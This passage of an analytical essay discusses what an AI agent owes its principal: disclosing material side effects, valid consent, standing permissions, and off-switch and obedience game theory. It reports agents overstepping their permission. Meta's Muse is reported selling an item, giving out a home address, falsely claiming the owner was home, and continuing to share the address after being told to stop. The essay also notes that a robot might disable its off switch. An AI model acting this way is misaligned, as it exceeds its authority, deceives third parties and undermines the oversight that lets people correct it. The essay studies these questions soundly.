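The exceptions are narrow. A patient may decide she doesn't want to know. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, and may withhold information that would seriously damage a patient's health. But the Supreme Court warned doctors not to use this last exception to stop a patient from making a choice they think unwise. The obstetrician had predicted that her patients would choose differently if she told them about the risk, which was strong evidence that the risk was material.

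Lawyers have a similar duty. Nearly all American states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.4 requires a lawyer to keep the client reasonably informed, consult the client about how to achieve the client's goals, and explain enough for the client to make informed decisions. Under the official comment, a lawyer should ordinarily consult the client about tactics that are likely to involve significant expense or to injure or coerce others, but need not describe trial strategy in detail. The duty to consult covers both versions of the clinic example, since one involves a $500 fee and the other harm to patients.

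### Why she cannot simply ask

In ordinary economic models of uncertainty, a person assigns a probability to every possible outcome. If the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the new service misses some patients, she can work out what checking is worth to her and then ask. Economists use the term unawareness for cases where a person has never conceived of an outcome. She then assigns it no probability, so she sees no value in asking about it and does not ask.

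Unawareness also removes a pressure that often makes experts disclose what they know. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) shows why a seller who can prove a product's quality will often do so even if it is mediocre. Buyers know the seller could have provided proof, so they take silence to mean the product is bad. But this requires buyers to notice the silence. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness* (2021), show that the pressure can fail when the listener is unaware of what is being left out. The manager has not thought of landlines, so cannot be suspicious that the agent has said nothing about them.

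Auster and Pavoni's *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness* (2024) studies an expert who knows better than his principal which options exist and how well each would work. He decides which options to reveal to her, and he might choose them to suit himself. She then decides which of those he is allowed to use, and he picks one once he knows the circumstances. She can't pay him to share her goals.

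Suppose a client hires a consultant to choose a computer system. The right amount to spend, s, depends on technical details that only the consultant will learn. To the client, every amount from $0 to $100,000 is equally likely. The consultant prefers to spend $20,000 more than s. If they spend y, with y and s in thousands of dollars, the client's loss is (y − s)² and the consultant's loss is (y − s − 20)².

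Suppose first that she knows she could spend any amount. Her best rule is to let him choose freely up to a cap. A cap of c limits him when he would like to spend more than c, which happens when s is above c − 20. The best cap equals the average right amount in those cases, so c = (c − 20 + 100)/2, which gives $80,000.

Now suppose she knows only about the systems he mentions, and he mentions every system up to $63,000 and one for $97,000, but none in between. If she allows the $97,000 system, he will choose it whenever s is above 60, because his ideal is then closer to 97 than to 63. The right amount in those cases averages 80. Since 63 and 97 are equally far from 80, she does no worse by allowing the $97,000 system, and if it cost slightly less she would prefer to allow it. So he gets to spend $97,000, which she would never have permitted if she had known about the $80,000 system. His average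 loss falls by about two thirds and hers rises by about a quarter.

Auster and Pavoni show more generally that, under certain conditions, the expert does best by leaving the principal unaware of relevant options, because restricting him then looks worse to her. They also find that a principal with limited awareness accepts more of the expert's proposals because she infers less from them. The example assumes that the client doesn't wonder why nothing costs $80,000, which somebody who bought computer systems every year would ask.

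The same thing can happen at the clinic even if the agent says nothing false. A manager who would pay $40 to prevent a missed appointment accepts the full switch if she thinks the only alternative is to move nobody. An agent that tells her about the landlines, but not that those patients could stay where they are, will therefore get her approval for a choice that is $160 a month worse for her. It could leave out that option because it is trying to finish the job, or because it never thought of it. So the agent has to describe the side effect honestly and also mention the reasonable alternatives, as a doctor does.

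### A test for an AI agent

The rules for brokers, doctors and lawyers suggest a test. Before or during a task, an agent should tell its principal about an effect it expects, unless she already knows of it, if either:

- a reasonable person in her position would be likely to attach significance to the effect in deciding whether or how to go ahead; or
- the agent has reason to think that this particular principal would.

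The agent should tell the principal about a side effect if it predicts that she would change her instruction on hearing about it. This takes judgement, but the agent should judge whether the effect would matter to her, not whether it matters to the agent or whether other software would have mentioned it.

Each half of the test catches effects that the other misses. Normally nobody cares about the new sender's number, but the agent should mention it if scammers texted the clinic's patients last year and the manager has told them ever since to trust only the old one. The reasonable-person half matters most when the harm falls on third parties. The agent should mention missed appointments even to a manager who doesn't care about them, because a reasonable manager would care and the patients are not in the conversation to raise the issue. The agent also often knows little about a new user's wishes,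 and then its best guide is what a reasonable person would want.

There is no fixed probability above which a side effect is worth mentioning. The UK Supreme Court said that the importance of a medical risk depends on its likelihood, its nature, how it would affect the patient's life, how much the patient wants the benefit, and the alternatives. It cited guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, that doctors should mention a serious harm even if it is very unlikely, and lesser complications if they are frequent. That is a sensible starting point for agents too. For example, a small chance of deleting a clinic's records and a high chance of six missed appointments are both worth mentioning.

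The answer can depend on how the agent describes the effect. In Montgomery's case, the Scottish judges looked at the chance of a grave injury, which was well under 1%, while the Supreme Court looked at the 9–10% chance of an obstetric emergency that was frightening and dangerous in itself. At the clinic, each of the 60 landline patients has roughly a 10% chance of missing an appointment in a given month because of the switch, but if they forget independently, the chance that at least one does is about 99.8%. The manager is deciding for all of them, so the agent should tell her to expect about six missed appointments a month.

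An irreversible harm is more significant than one that somebody can fix in an afternoon, but reversibility matters even more in deciding when to tell the principal.

The $500 contract fee also passes the test, although it is small next to a saving of $4,800 a year. If the old contract expires two weeks after the deadline, waiting would cost the clinic about $187 in lost savings but avoid the whole fee, so a reasonable manager could easily prefer to wait. If the contract had another year to run, hardly anyone would wait, but the agent should still mention the fee in one sentence, since a manager would want to know about a $500 bill before it arrives.

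For the landlines, a message like this would pass:

> The new text service can't reach landlines, and 60 of our patients have only a landline. The old service phones them. If we move them, they'll get no reminder, and I expect about 6 more missed appointments a month (a rough guess, since some may have other ways of remembering). Keeping just those 60 on the old service would cost $80 a month, so you'd save $320 instead of $400. On Friday I'll move everyone else and leave these 60 where they are until I hear from you. Do you want to keep them on the old service or move them too?

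The message opens with the fact she doesn't know, in words that need no knowledge of phone systems. It gives the size of the harm and who bears it, makes clear that the number is a guess, and includes the option she would not have thought of. It tells her what will happen if she doesn't reply, and leaves out how the agent found the landlines and which companies it considered, since those details wouldn't help her decide.

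### Before, during or after

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal et al., 2024) lists twelve problems that arise when people and AI agents communicate. Five are about what an agent has to convey to its user: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, whether it has caused side effects, and whether it reached the goal. The list treats side effects as a separate item only once they have happened, but an agent that foresees one can mention it when telling the user what it is about to do. The paper analyses examples and reports no experiment, so it cannot show which timing works best.

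Telling the principal before acting keeps all her options open. It is the right choice if the effect is hard to undo and somebody would mind, as with the missed appointments or the $500 fee. The agent should also tell her as soon as it is reasonably sure. The clinic's agent worked out the landline problem on Wednesday, so the manager could have had two days to answer instead of an hour on Friday afternoon.

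The cost of waiting is usually easy to estimate. Each day's delay in ending the old contract costs about $13. If there is a 10% chance that the manager would rather wait out the contract and save a net $313, asking her is worth about $31, which justifies a delay of roughly two days. If she is away for two weeks, the agent would do better to ask someone else who can answer.

The agent could instead tell her and carry on unless she stops it. This can be enough if she is likely to read the message before any harm is done and the agent can reverse the change. For example, patients with mobile phones will start getting texts from a number they don't recognise, and some will probably ring reception to check. The agent can tell the manager this as it makes the change. If she reads the message the next morning, she can warn the receptionist or pause the switch, and the worst that can happen is a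 few extra phone calls.

For the landline patients, carrying on is worse than waiting. Leaving them on the old service costs the clinic less than $3 a day. Moving them would lead to about one missed appointment every five days until she reads the message, which comes to $8 a day if she values each at $40. Bansal and colleagues treat communication as building common ground, which requires each side to have some evidence that the other has understood. An unanswered email provides very little, so if the agent carries on and hears no objection, it still doesn't know whether anyone is aware of the problem.

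The agent can also report afterwards. California's civil code requires agents to use ordinary diligence to keep their principals informed of what they do, so a report is normally due anyway. A report afterwards is enough for minor, reversible effects, such as correcting the format of a few phone numbers, and sometimes it is all the agent can manage. Under the comment on the lawyers' rule, whether a lawyer must consult the client first depends on how important the action is and how feasible it is to consult. In the middle of a trial, a lawyer may have to decide at once, but must then tell the client what was done. Similarly, an AI agent that spends $80 to keep the phone reminders going because the old contract is about to lapse should tell the manager straight away.

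If an agent foresees a material effect and has time to mention it, it should tell the principal while the principal can still choose, rather than wait for the final report. As the gym booking showed, a later report cannot restore a lost choice. Logging the effect is not enough either, because the manager would have to know about the landlines to search for them.

### Burying the important item

One objection is that agents will tell people too much. A cautious agent might list the new sender's number, the changed delivery times, the old company's lost income, the effect on landlines and fifteen other side effects, and the manager would stop reading after the first few.

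A principal who gets too many warnings from an agent may start to ignore them, and there is good evidence for this worry. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) argues that laws requiring businesses to inform consumers have mostly failed, partly because the disclosures are too long and too numerous. Hospital software that warns doctors about drug interactions has a similar problem. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of such warnings and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those warnings were probably irrelevant, so overriding them was often reasonable. But a doctor who has dismissed forty irrelevant warnings is more likely to dismiss an important one.

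One reply is that the test requires the agent to disclose only material effects, and at the clinic only one of about twenty is material. The UK Supreme Court made the same point about doctors, who do not meet their duty by bombarding patients with technical information or routinely asking them to sign forms. The objection is therefore a reason to apply the test strictly. An agent should not include a trivial item just to be safe, because it can distract the principal from the material ones. If each extra line makes the manager 5% less likely to notice the landlines, ten extra lines reduce her chance of noticing them to about 60% of what it was.

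One could object that this hands the choice back to the agent. If the agent decides which effects are material, it decides what she becomes aware of, and the consultant in the example did that to his client's disadvantage. A link to the full list would let her or someone else at the clinic check what the agent left out, but it won't help her on Friday, because she has no reason to open it. I think the best an agent can do is accept some clutter where its judgement is least reliable. It should be quicker to mention effects that are permanent, that fall on third parties, or that would count against finishing the task.

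The manager can also set her own threshold. She might ask to hear about anything that affects patients and any unexpected cost above $100, and to get a weekly summary of everything else. Section 8.11 allows this, since a principal can say which facts she doesn't want. However, she sets the threshold before she knows what it will screen out. A manager who has never thought about landlines might well say "only tell me about problems with the software", but the agent should still tell her that 60 patients will miss their reminders.

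Even an agent that filters well on each task can send its principal too many messages. If it does fifty tasks a day and finds one material effect in every tenth task, it will have five things to tell her each day, and other agents may be writing to her as well. Bansal and colleagues regard the right level of detail as an open problem. Timing helps a little, because only effects that will soon become permanent need to interrupt her. The agent can collect the rest into one daily message, with those that need a decision at the top. If some effects keep recurring, it can ask her once for a general rule. For example, if the clinic changes suppliers several times a year, the agent could ask what she wants to do about patients whom a new service cannot reach.

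## When a principal's yes counts as acceptance

The manager opens the agent's message and clicks "Move them too". If she read it and made up her mind, her click is a decision by the person entitled to make it, but if she was only clearing her screen before a meeting, it gives the agent no new information about her wishes.

### What a valid yes needs

In medicine and law, consent is usually valid only if the person has been told what matters, understands it, is competent to decide, and is free to refuse. The American Bar Association turned these conditions into a definition for lawyers in 2002. According to *Informed Consent in the Practice of Law*, the association chose the term "informed consent" because lawyers already knew it from medicine. Rule 1.0(e) of the Model Rules, as Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Lawyers' Lawyer Newsletter* (2021) quotes it, defines the term as a person's agreement to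 a plan after the lawyer has adequately explained its "material risks" and any "reasonably available alternatives".

Most permission prompts disclose too little. "Allow the agent to edit reminder settings?" describes an operation but no risks or alternatives. How much a prompt must disclose depends on what the agent knows. In a 2018 case about a law firm, cited by the Bar Association of San Francisco, the California Supreme Court held that a client's consent must rest on all the material facts the attorney knows and can reveal. By that standard, the short prompt might be adequate on Monday, before the agent has looked at any phone numbers, but not on Wednesday, after it has checked them.

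Understanding is harder to check. In a medical case quoted by the North Carolina State Bar, the North Carolina Supreme Court called consent "meaningless" without adequate information and an understanding of the risks. An agent cannot see whether the manager understood, but it has some clues. Its message about the landlines is about 100 words long and takes most people 20 to 30 seconds to read. If she answers two seconds after opening it, she has not read it. A slow answer is much weaker evidence that she did, since she may have been on the phone. The wording of the buttons helps more than the timing. She can press "Approve" without knowing what it refers to, but a button marked "Stop reminders for 60 patients" gives her the main point even if she skipped the message.

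The manager is competent to run a clinic, but other users may need more help. The Practising Law Institute advises lawyers whose clients have diminished capacity to consider breaking the information into smaller parts or explaining the larger ideas in less detail, and an agent can do the same. An agent also may not know who clicked, a problem lawyers rarely face. A receptionist at the manager's unlocked computer could be able to weigh the question but have no authority to answer it.

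Even without a threat, a prompt can pressure the manager to say yes. If the only buttons are "Approve" and "Cancel task", she can protect the 60 patients only by giving up the whole $400 saving. Asking at 4:55 p.m. on a Friday has a similar effect. She can refuse freely only if she can turn down the side effect and keep the rest of the task. Silence doesn't count as a yes either. Under the official comment on Rule 1.0, a lawyer may not, in general, assume consent from a client's silence.

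### How people answer agents' prompts

The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The figure was 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

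If 97% of commands were safe, a user who read every word would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. To find out whether people were reading, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command came early in a session and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more prompts.

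Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model checks each action and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers had let through. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had missed.

There are reasons to discount these numbers a little. Anthropic used them to justify replacing prompts with its own product. The testers worked in a practice environment, where a deleted file would have done them no harm, and a developer looking after a real customer database might read more closely. The fall from 17% to 5% could partly be because people who approve everything reach a fiftieth prompt sooner. But even if real users were three times as alert as the testers, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

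Anthropic's article doesn't report how long the testers looked at each prompt. Studies of other consent screens suggest that people pay them little attention. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms of service would have taken at least 15 minutes to read. The students spent 51 seconds on average, and nearly all of them missed a clause that gave away their first-born child. Short prompts also get little attention. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that 17% of people paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered three questions about what permissions meant.

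People pay more attention to some requests for approval than to others. Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole piece of work before it starts, and users reject 39% of those plans. Some of these rejections will have nothing to do with risk, because a developer may prefer another design. But users must be reading the plans to reject so many. They care about where the work is going, which a plan describes and a single command seldom does.

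Huang recommends this approach and points to coding tools that ask the user to approve a description of the finished state before writing any code. That would help the clinic, but not enough. The manager would immediately approve "All reminders go through the new service by Friday", which is correct but doesn't mention the landlines. The agent would have to add them to the plan.

### Permission in advance

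Many users give an agent standing permission to carry out a whole class of actions without asking each time. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point switched the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

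Matt Robb, the Toronto reviewer whose keyboard Meta's Muse agent sold in September 2026, had given the agent standing permission to handle his Facebook Marketplace messages. He could allow this once or always, and he chose always, according to NTV's *Satış yapacaktı, yapay zeka pazarlık yapıp alıcıyı evine gönderdi* (2026). He had also entered his address as the pickup location, but he still expected Muse to check with him about offers.

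The sum was small. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, which relies on Robb's screenshots, gives the listing price as CA$15, and Lautier, in *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur*, says that Muse took CA$10. Mint, however, put the offer at $600. Muse then sent the buyer Robb's address. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. and messaged that he was outside. Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale, but Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" from his account. The buyer left after about 20 minutes and gave Robb a negative rating.

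David Singleton, an executive in Meta's AI division, first replied that in every similar report Meta had looked into, Muse had followed direct instructions and asked for the proper permissions. After reviewing Robb's case, he said there had been "no breach of privacy controls", according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). The permission covered a reply template that contained the address. Robb says Meta has promised to make the prompt clearer.

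Meta may well be right that its controls worked as designed, but Robb had not accepted having a stranger come to his door. He had thought about answering messages and about where a buyer would eventually collect the keyboard, but not about what the two settings would do together. When people allow a class of actions, they picture the typical ones, not the effects they haven't considered. At the clinic, a manager who clicked "always allow" for changes to reminder settings would have been thinking about fonts and sending times.

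Meta wrote the prompt and knew what the template contained, though one could say that Robb should have known what "always" means and chosen "once". Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar case in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. A user asks an agent to buy what she needs for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys her an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have built a more reliable model, the company running the agent could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have withheld her credit card, so each can blame the others. Meta already has a better design for spending money. Global News' *Loblaw now allows users to buy groceries via Meta’s Muse AI* reports that Muse asks for approval with the exact details of a purchase. Muse could treat a home address the same way.

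A person also has to be able to take back a standing permission. Robb says that after he told Muse to stop sharing his address, he asked some friends to test it, and it sent the address to five of them.

An automated check can make the same mistake about permission. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, when an employee said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), the check took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. It also treated a single earlier approval of a similar action as general permission. Anthropic instructs the check to be stricter than this and to treat whatever the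 agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

There is still a good case for standing permissions. Someone who has to approve every step can't start a long task and leave it running. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although the keenest developers may also be the first to adopt it. The prompts that a standing permission removes also gave little protection. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day, spends ten seconds on each, and catches 5% of the dangerous ones. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, she stops one dangerous action every 200 working days and spends about 55 hours on prompts to do it. If the software instead showed her only ten of every 1,000 actions, including the dangerous one, she could spend a minute on each. Even if she caught only half of the dangerous ones, each catch would take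 20 minutes.

When Muse was launched, Techlicious predicted that people who use an agent to avoid busywork would click through its requests without reading them. This makes standing permissions sensible for routine actions, and the agreed scope in OpenAI's Model Spec is a more careful form of standing permission. But the filter has to check for the right things. Auto mode mainly checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, so it would probably classify moving 60 records from one reminder service to another as harmless.

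It seems fairest to treat a standing permission, such as "always", as acceptance of the ordinary effects of that class of actions. If the agent foresees a material effect that the user probably didn't have in mind, it should still ask about it. Some users will find this annoying, because they chose "always" to avoid questions. But if the agent asks only about effects that pass the test for disclosure, it will ask rarely, and users are more likely to think about a rare question before answering.

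### Accepting an act afterwards

A principal can also accept an act after it has happened, which lawyers call ratification. Under the Third Restatement of Agency, she ratifies an act by showing that she agrees to be bound by it, or by behaving as if she does, for example by knowingly keeping the proceeds. The act then has the same legal effect as if she had authorised it beforehand. Ratification is again only an analogy when the agent is software.

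Under Section 4.06, a ratification does not bind a person who did not know the material facts. Suppose the agent moves every patient to the new reminder service on Friday and tells the manager on Monday that the move is complete. The manager replies "Great, thanks", and the clinic saves $400 a month for a year. She has not ratified the missed appointments, because nobody told her about them.

A vague report is more troublesome. If the agent writes "There were minor issues with some patients, see attached" and the principal replies "Fine" without opening the attachment, a court might decide that she chose to go ahead without knowing the details. The comment on section 4.06 allows this when the facts she did have would have made a reasonable person look further. A hint can therefore move responsibility onto the principal without informing her, and a developer worried about complaints might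 be tempted to have its agents hint often. Under the same Restatement, anyone who obtains a ratification by misrepresentation can't benefit from it, but a hint isn't quite a misrepresentation.

Even with a full report, she is less free to refuse on Monday than on Thursday. We supposed earlier that she would pay $40 to prevent a missed appointment, so keeping the 60 patients on the old service was worth $160 a month to her after its cost. If the old company charges $500 to reopen their accounts, she would need more than three months to recover the fee. A manager who expects to change suppliers again in the spring could reasonably accept on Monday what she would have refused on Thursday. An agent that foresees the effect and relies on her approval afterwards is therefore asking when she is most likely to say yes.

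Ratification works better where the agent could not have asked in time. If it spends $80 to extend the old contract for a month because the manager is away, she can approve the payment when she gets back, and little depends on her answer. Her approval covers only that payment, not another $80 the next time she is away.

### What her yes cannot do for the patients

Now suppose nothing is wrong with her answer. She read the message on Thursday, thought about it for a minute and decided to move the 60 patients anyway.

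The principal's yes would count as acceptance of the $500 contract fee, but not of harm to the patients. An old legal maxim holds that no wrong is done to someone who is willing, but it applies only to the person who was willing, and nobody has asked the patients.

A clinic doesn't need its patients' consent to stop opening on Saturdays, even though this will inconvenience some of them. It does need a good enough reason, and it should probably warn them. When the manager says yes, somebody with authority has weighed the harm and will answer for it. That was missing when only the agent knew about the harm. The manager can explain her decision to a patient who complains, but she can't say that the patient agreed to it.

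Some effects need more than a good reason on the principal's side. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) quotes Veronica Rivera, a computer security researcher, who told the Associated Press that an agent reading its user's inbox also reads what friends and family have sent, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that". The user can let the agent read her own messages, but it is much less clear that she can let it read theirs. The keyboard buyer had brought his wife and daughter to Robb's building, and he thought throughout that he was talking to Robb. Even if Robb had understood the permission fully, he could not have agreed on the buyer's behalf to a false message saying that someone was home.

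People disagree about what the agent should do for the 60 patients once the manager has decided. One view is that it should carry out the instruction, because she answers to the patients and the clinic's owners and knows things the agent doesn't. If the agent overruled her, thousands of other clinics using the same model might end up with the same reminder policy, which no patient or manager had chosen. The weakness of this view is that it sets no limit on harm, so the agent would also obey if the harm were much worse, which the law would not excuse in a human agent.

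Another view is that the agent should object and then comply. Lawyers do roughly this. They may raise moral considerations with a client, but according to the official comment on Rule 1.2, they usually defer to the client on expense and on concern for third persons who might be harmed. Those two categories cover the contract fee and the patients. Anthropic's constitution describes a similar approach for Claude. Critics can fairly say that objecting takes the agent no effort and may become a ritual. If the agent objects to every decision that inconveniences someone, the manager will learn to skip the objections as she skips the prompts.

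The third view is that the agent should move everyone else, leave the 60 where they are and tell her it has done so. The agent would be the one removing the reminders, and she can still move the 60 patients herself in a few minutes. The Model Rules similarly forbid lawyers to help with a crime or fraud and let them withdraw when a client insists on something they find repugnant. But six missed check-ups a month are far from repugnant. The agent's estimate is also a rough guess, and users will soon replace a tool that refuses over modest harms.

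At the clinic, objecting once and then complying seems right. The objection should also include something she can use, such as an offer to send the 60 patients a letter saying that the phone reminders will stop. At a dollar each, the letters would cost less than one month of the old service, and the patients could then write their appointments in a diary. She has to approve the letter because it goes out in the clinic's name.

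But if one of the 60 is due for a life-saving infusion, the agent should decline to move that patient and tell the manager why. This is a mild refusal as long as the manager can make the change herself. If only the agent has access to the reminder system, its refusal is effectively final, and it should ask her to take the question to one of the clinic's doctors, who can judge what a missed infusion would do.

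## Acting on the agent's own forecast without asking

Asking the manager takes up her time, and people often approve prompts without reading them. An agent that can predict missed appointments can probably predict a fair amount about the manager too, so it could predict her answer about the 60 patients and act on that without asking her.

### What her answer is worth

Compared with the restrained plan, which leaves the 60 patients on the old service, moving them saves another $80 a month. Suppose the manager either doesn't mind the six missed appointments or counts each one as a $50 loss. Moving the patients is then worth $80 a month if she doesn't mind, and 80 − 6 × 50 = −$220 if she does. The agent is 90% sure that she doesn't mind.

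If the agent moves them without asking, the expected value is 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 220 = $50 a month. If it asks and she answers correctly, it moves them only when she doesn't mind, so the expected value is 0.9 × 80 = $72. Her answer removes a one-in-ten chance of a $220 loss, which makes it worth $22 a month, less the cost of asking.

The value of her answer falls as the agent becomes more confident. At 99% confidence it is worth $2.20 a month, and at 99.9% it is worth 22 cents, which is hardly enough to justify interrupting her.

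The manager may also answer wrongly. If she does so with probability e, asking is worth 0.9 × (1 − e) × 80 − 0.1 × e × 220 = 72 − 94e. Even if asking takes no time or money, it is better than acting without asking only if e is below 22/94, or about 0.23. For an agent that is 99% sure, the limit is about 0.03. So the surer the agent is, the more reliable the manager has to be for asking to help.

This treats both kinds of mistake as equally likely, but people who click through prompts mostly err by approving things they should refuse. If the manager approved everything, asking would give the same result as acting, minus the cost of the question. If she never refused by mistake and had a 13.6% chance of catching a switch she would object to, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, asking would be worth about $53. Wrong approvals can make the question nearly worthless,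 but apart from that cost, only a wrong refusal makes asking worse than acting, because it gives up $80 that she would have wanted.

### The off-switch game

The calculation is a simple case of a result about robots that let people switch them off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the three principles of the approach to AI safety that this result comes from: the robot's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it is unsure at first what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

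*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes such a robot with a possible action worth U to the human. The robot doesn't know U but has beliefs about it. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or tell the human its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. At the clinic, the action is moving the 60 patients and "off" is the restrained plan.

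Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U to her. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two choices, is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. If she always decides correctly, the robot goes ahead exactly when U is positive. Compared with acting at once, waiting then saves the robot every loss it would have caused. Compared with switching itself off, waiting gains every benefit it would have missed. So Δ is the smaller of these two amounts:

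Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) ).

At the clinic, this is the smaller of $72 and $22. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. It is largest when the robot expects acting and holding back to turn out equally well. The clinic's agent reaches that point when it is about 73% sure that the manager doesn't mind, and her answer is then worth about $59 a month.

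The result changes when the robot is certain of U. If the human always decides correctly, the robot gains nothing by waiting for her, and if there is any chance that she will decide wrongly, waiting makes things worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is certain of what it should do, and it should not offer the toddler an off switch.

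Most people's judgment falls somewhere between perfect and a toddler's. The paper models the probability that a human approves an action worth U as π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic the human is. In this model, mistakes are more common when less is at stake. With β at $50, the manager would wrongly refuse the $80 saving 17% of the time and wrongly accept the $220 loss 1% of the time. Asking would be worth about $60 a month, still more than acting without asking. With β at $100, these rates would be 31% and 10%, and asking would be worth about $47 a month, slightly less than acting.

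If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π′(U) is how steeply the human's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value she adds by telling good actions from bad ones, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the expected loss from her interventions if they were random. When the robot is confident and the human is erratic, the first term is small, so the robot acts without asking.

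A developer could make the agent less confident so that it asks more often. But in their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Making it more uncertain than that reduced its value to the human, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly finds that a robot that is too uncertain defers so much that it is of little use.

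In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needs, and then decide for itself. The clinic's agent has other sources. Without taking any of the manager's time, it could read how she handled the last change of supplier and learn something about her attitude to disruption. But her old emails won't contain a view on patients she didn't know would be cut off.

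### Whether a robot should obey

The off-switch game doesn't include orders like the one the manager gave. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and may carry out each one or do something else. The human knows what she values, and the robot has to infer it from her orders. She usually orders the best action but sometimes makes a mistake.

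A robot that always obeys can do no better than the orders it receives. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse in expectation if it instead forms beliefs about a human's values from her orders, then takes the action that is best on average given those beliefs. This robot obeys every order only if the human never makes a mistake. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows an order only when the order is the best choice. Its advantage over an obedient robot is eventually largest when the human makes many mistakes, although it learns more slowly from her because her orders are less reliable evidence.

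At the clinic, a robot like this could easily misjudge the manager's values. Someone who knew about the landlines and still said "all" would have to value a missed appointment at less than about $13. A robot that treated the manager's order as evidence of her values would therefore conclude that she cares little about missed appointments, and it would take that belief into its next task. The paper's model assumes that people make random mistakes, but the manager's order was reasonable given her false belief about the phone system. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people's mistakes are not random, and they point to research on people with false beliefs.

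Their guarantee also assumes that the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. In simulations where it left something out, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Suppose the manager has promised the clinic's owners that the old contract will end completely. An agent whose model contains only money and appointments would see her insistence on "all" as a mistake and overrule it. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more often than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

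Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The method applies to a robot that estimates a human's values by finding those that make her orders most likely. Such a robot should nearly always agree with the first order it gets, because almost any sensible order is the best one under some set of values. So the robot obeys for the first ten rounds, treats each order as if it were the first, and checks whether its own choice would have matched. If it often wouldn't have, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped a robot with missing features and did not hurt the long-run performance of a robot without them. An agent could similarly ask about the first ten effects its principal hasn't considered, writing down its forecast of each answer before receiving it.

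### When each side knows something the other does not

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows whatever the robot knows about the action. Here the agent knows about the landlines and the manager doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its game, each side sees only part of the situation, and the AI acts, shuts itself off, or waits for the human's decision. Both want the same outcome, the human reasons perfectly, and waiting carries no penalty.

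If the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer to her without losing anything. The AI never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. In either case, the better-informed side can decide alone, even if its own knowledge is incomplete, because the other could never correct its mistakes.

Most situations are in between, including the clinic's, where the agent knows about phones and the manager knows her own priorities. In one example, an AI helps a person delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that works on just one of them, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

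| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from its waiting. With version 1.0 she refuses, because she would lose 1 on average. With version 2.0 she accepts and gains 2 on average. The overall average is 1.

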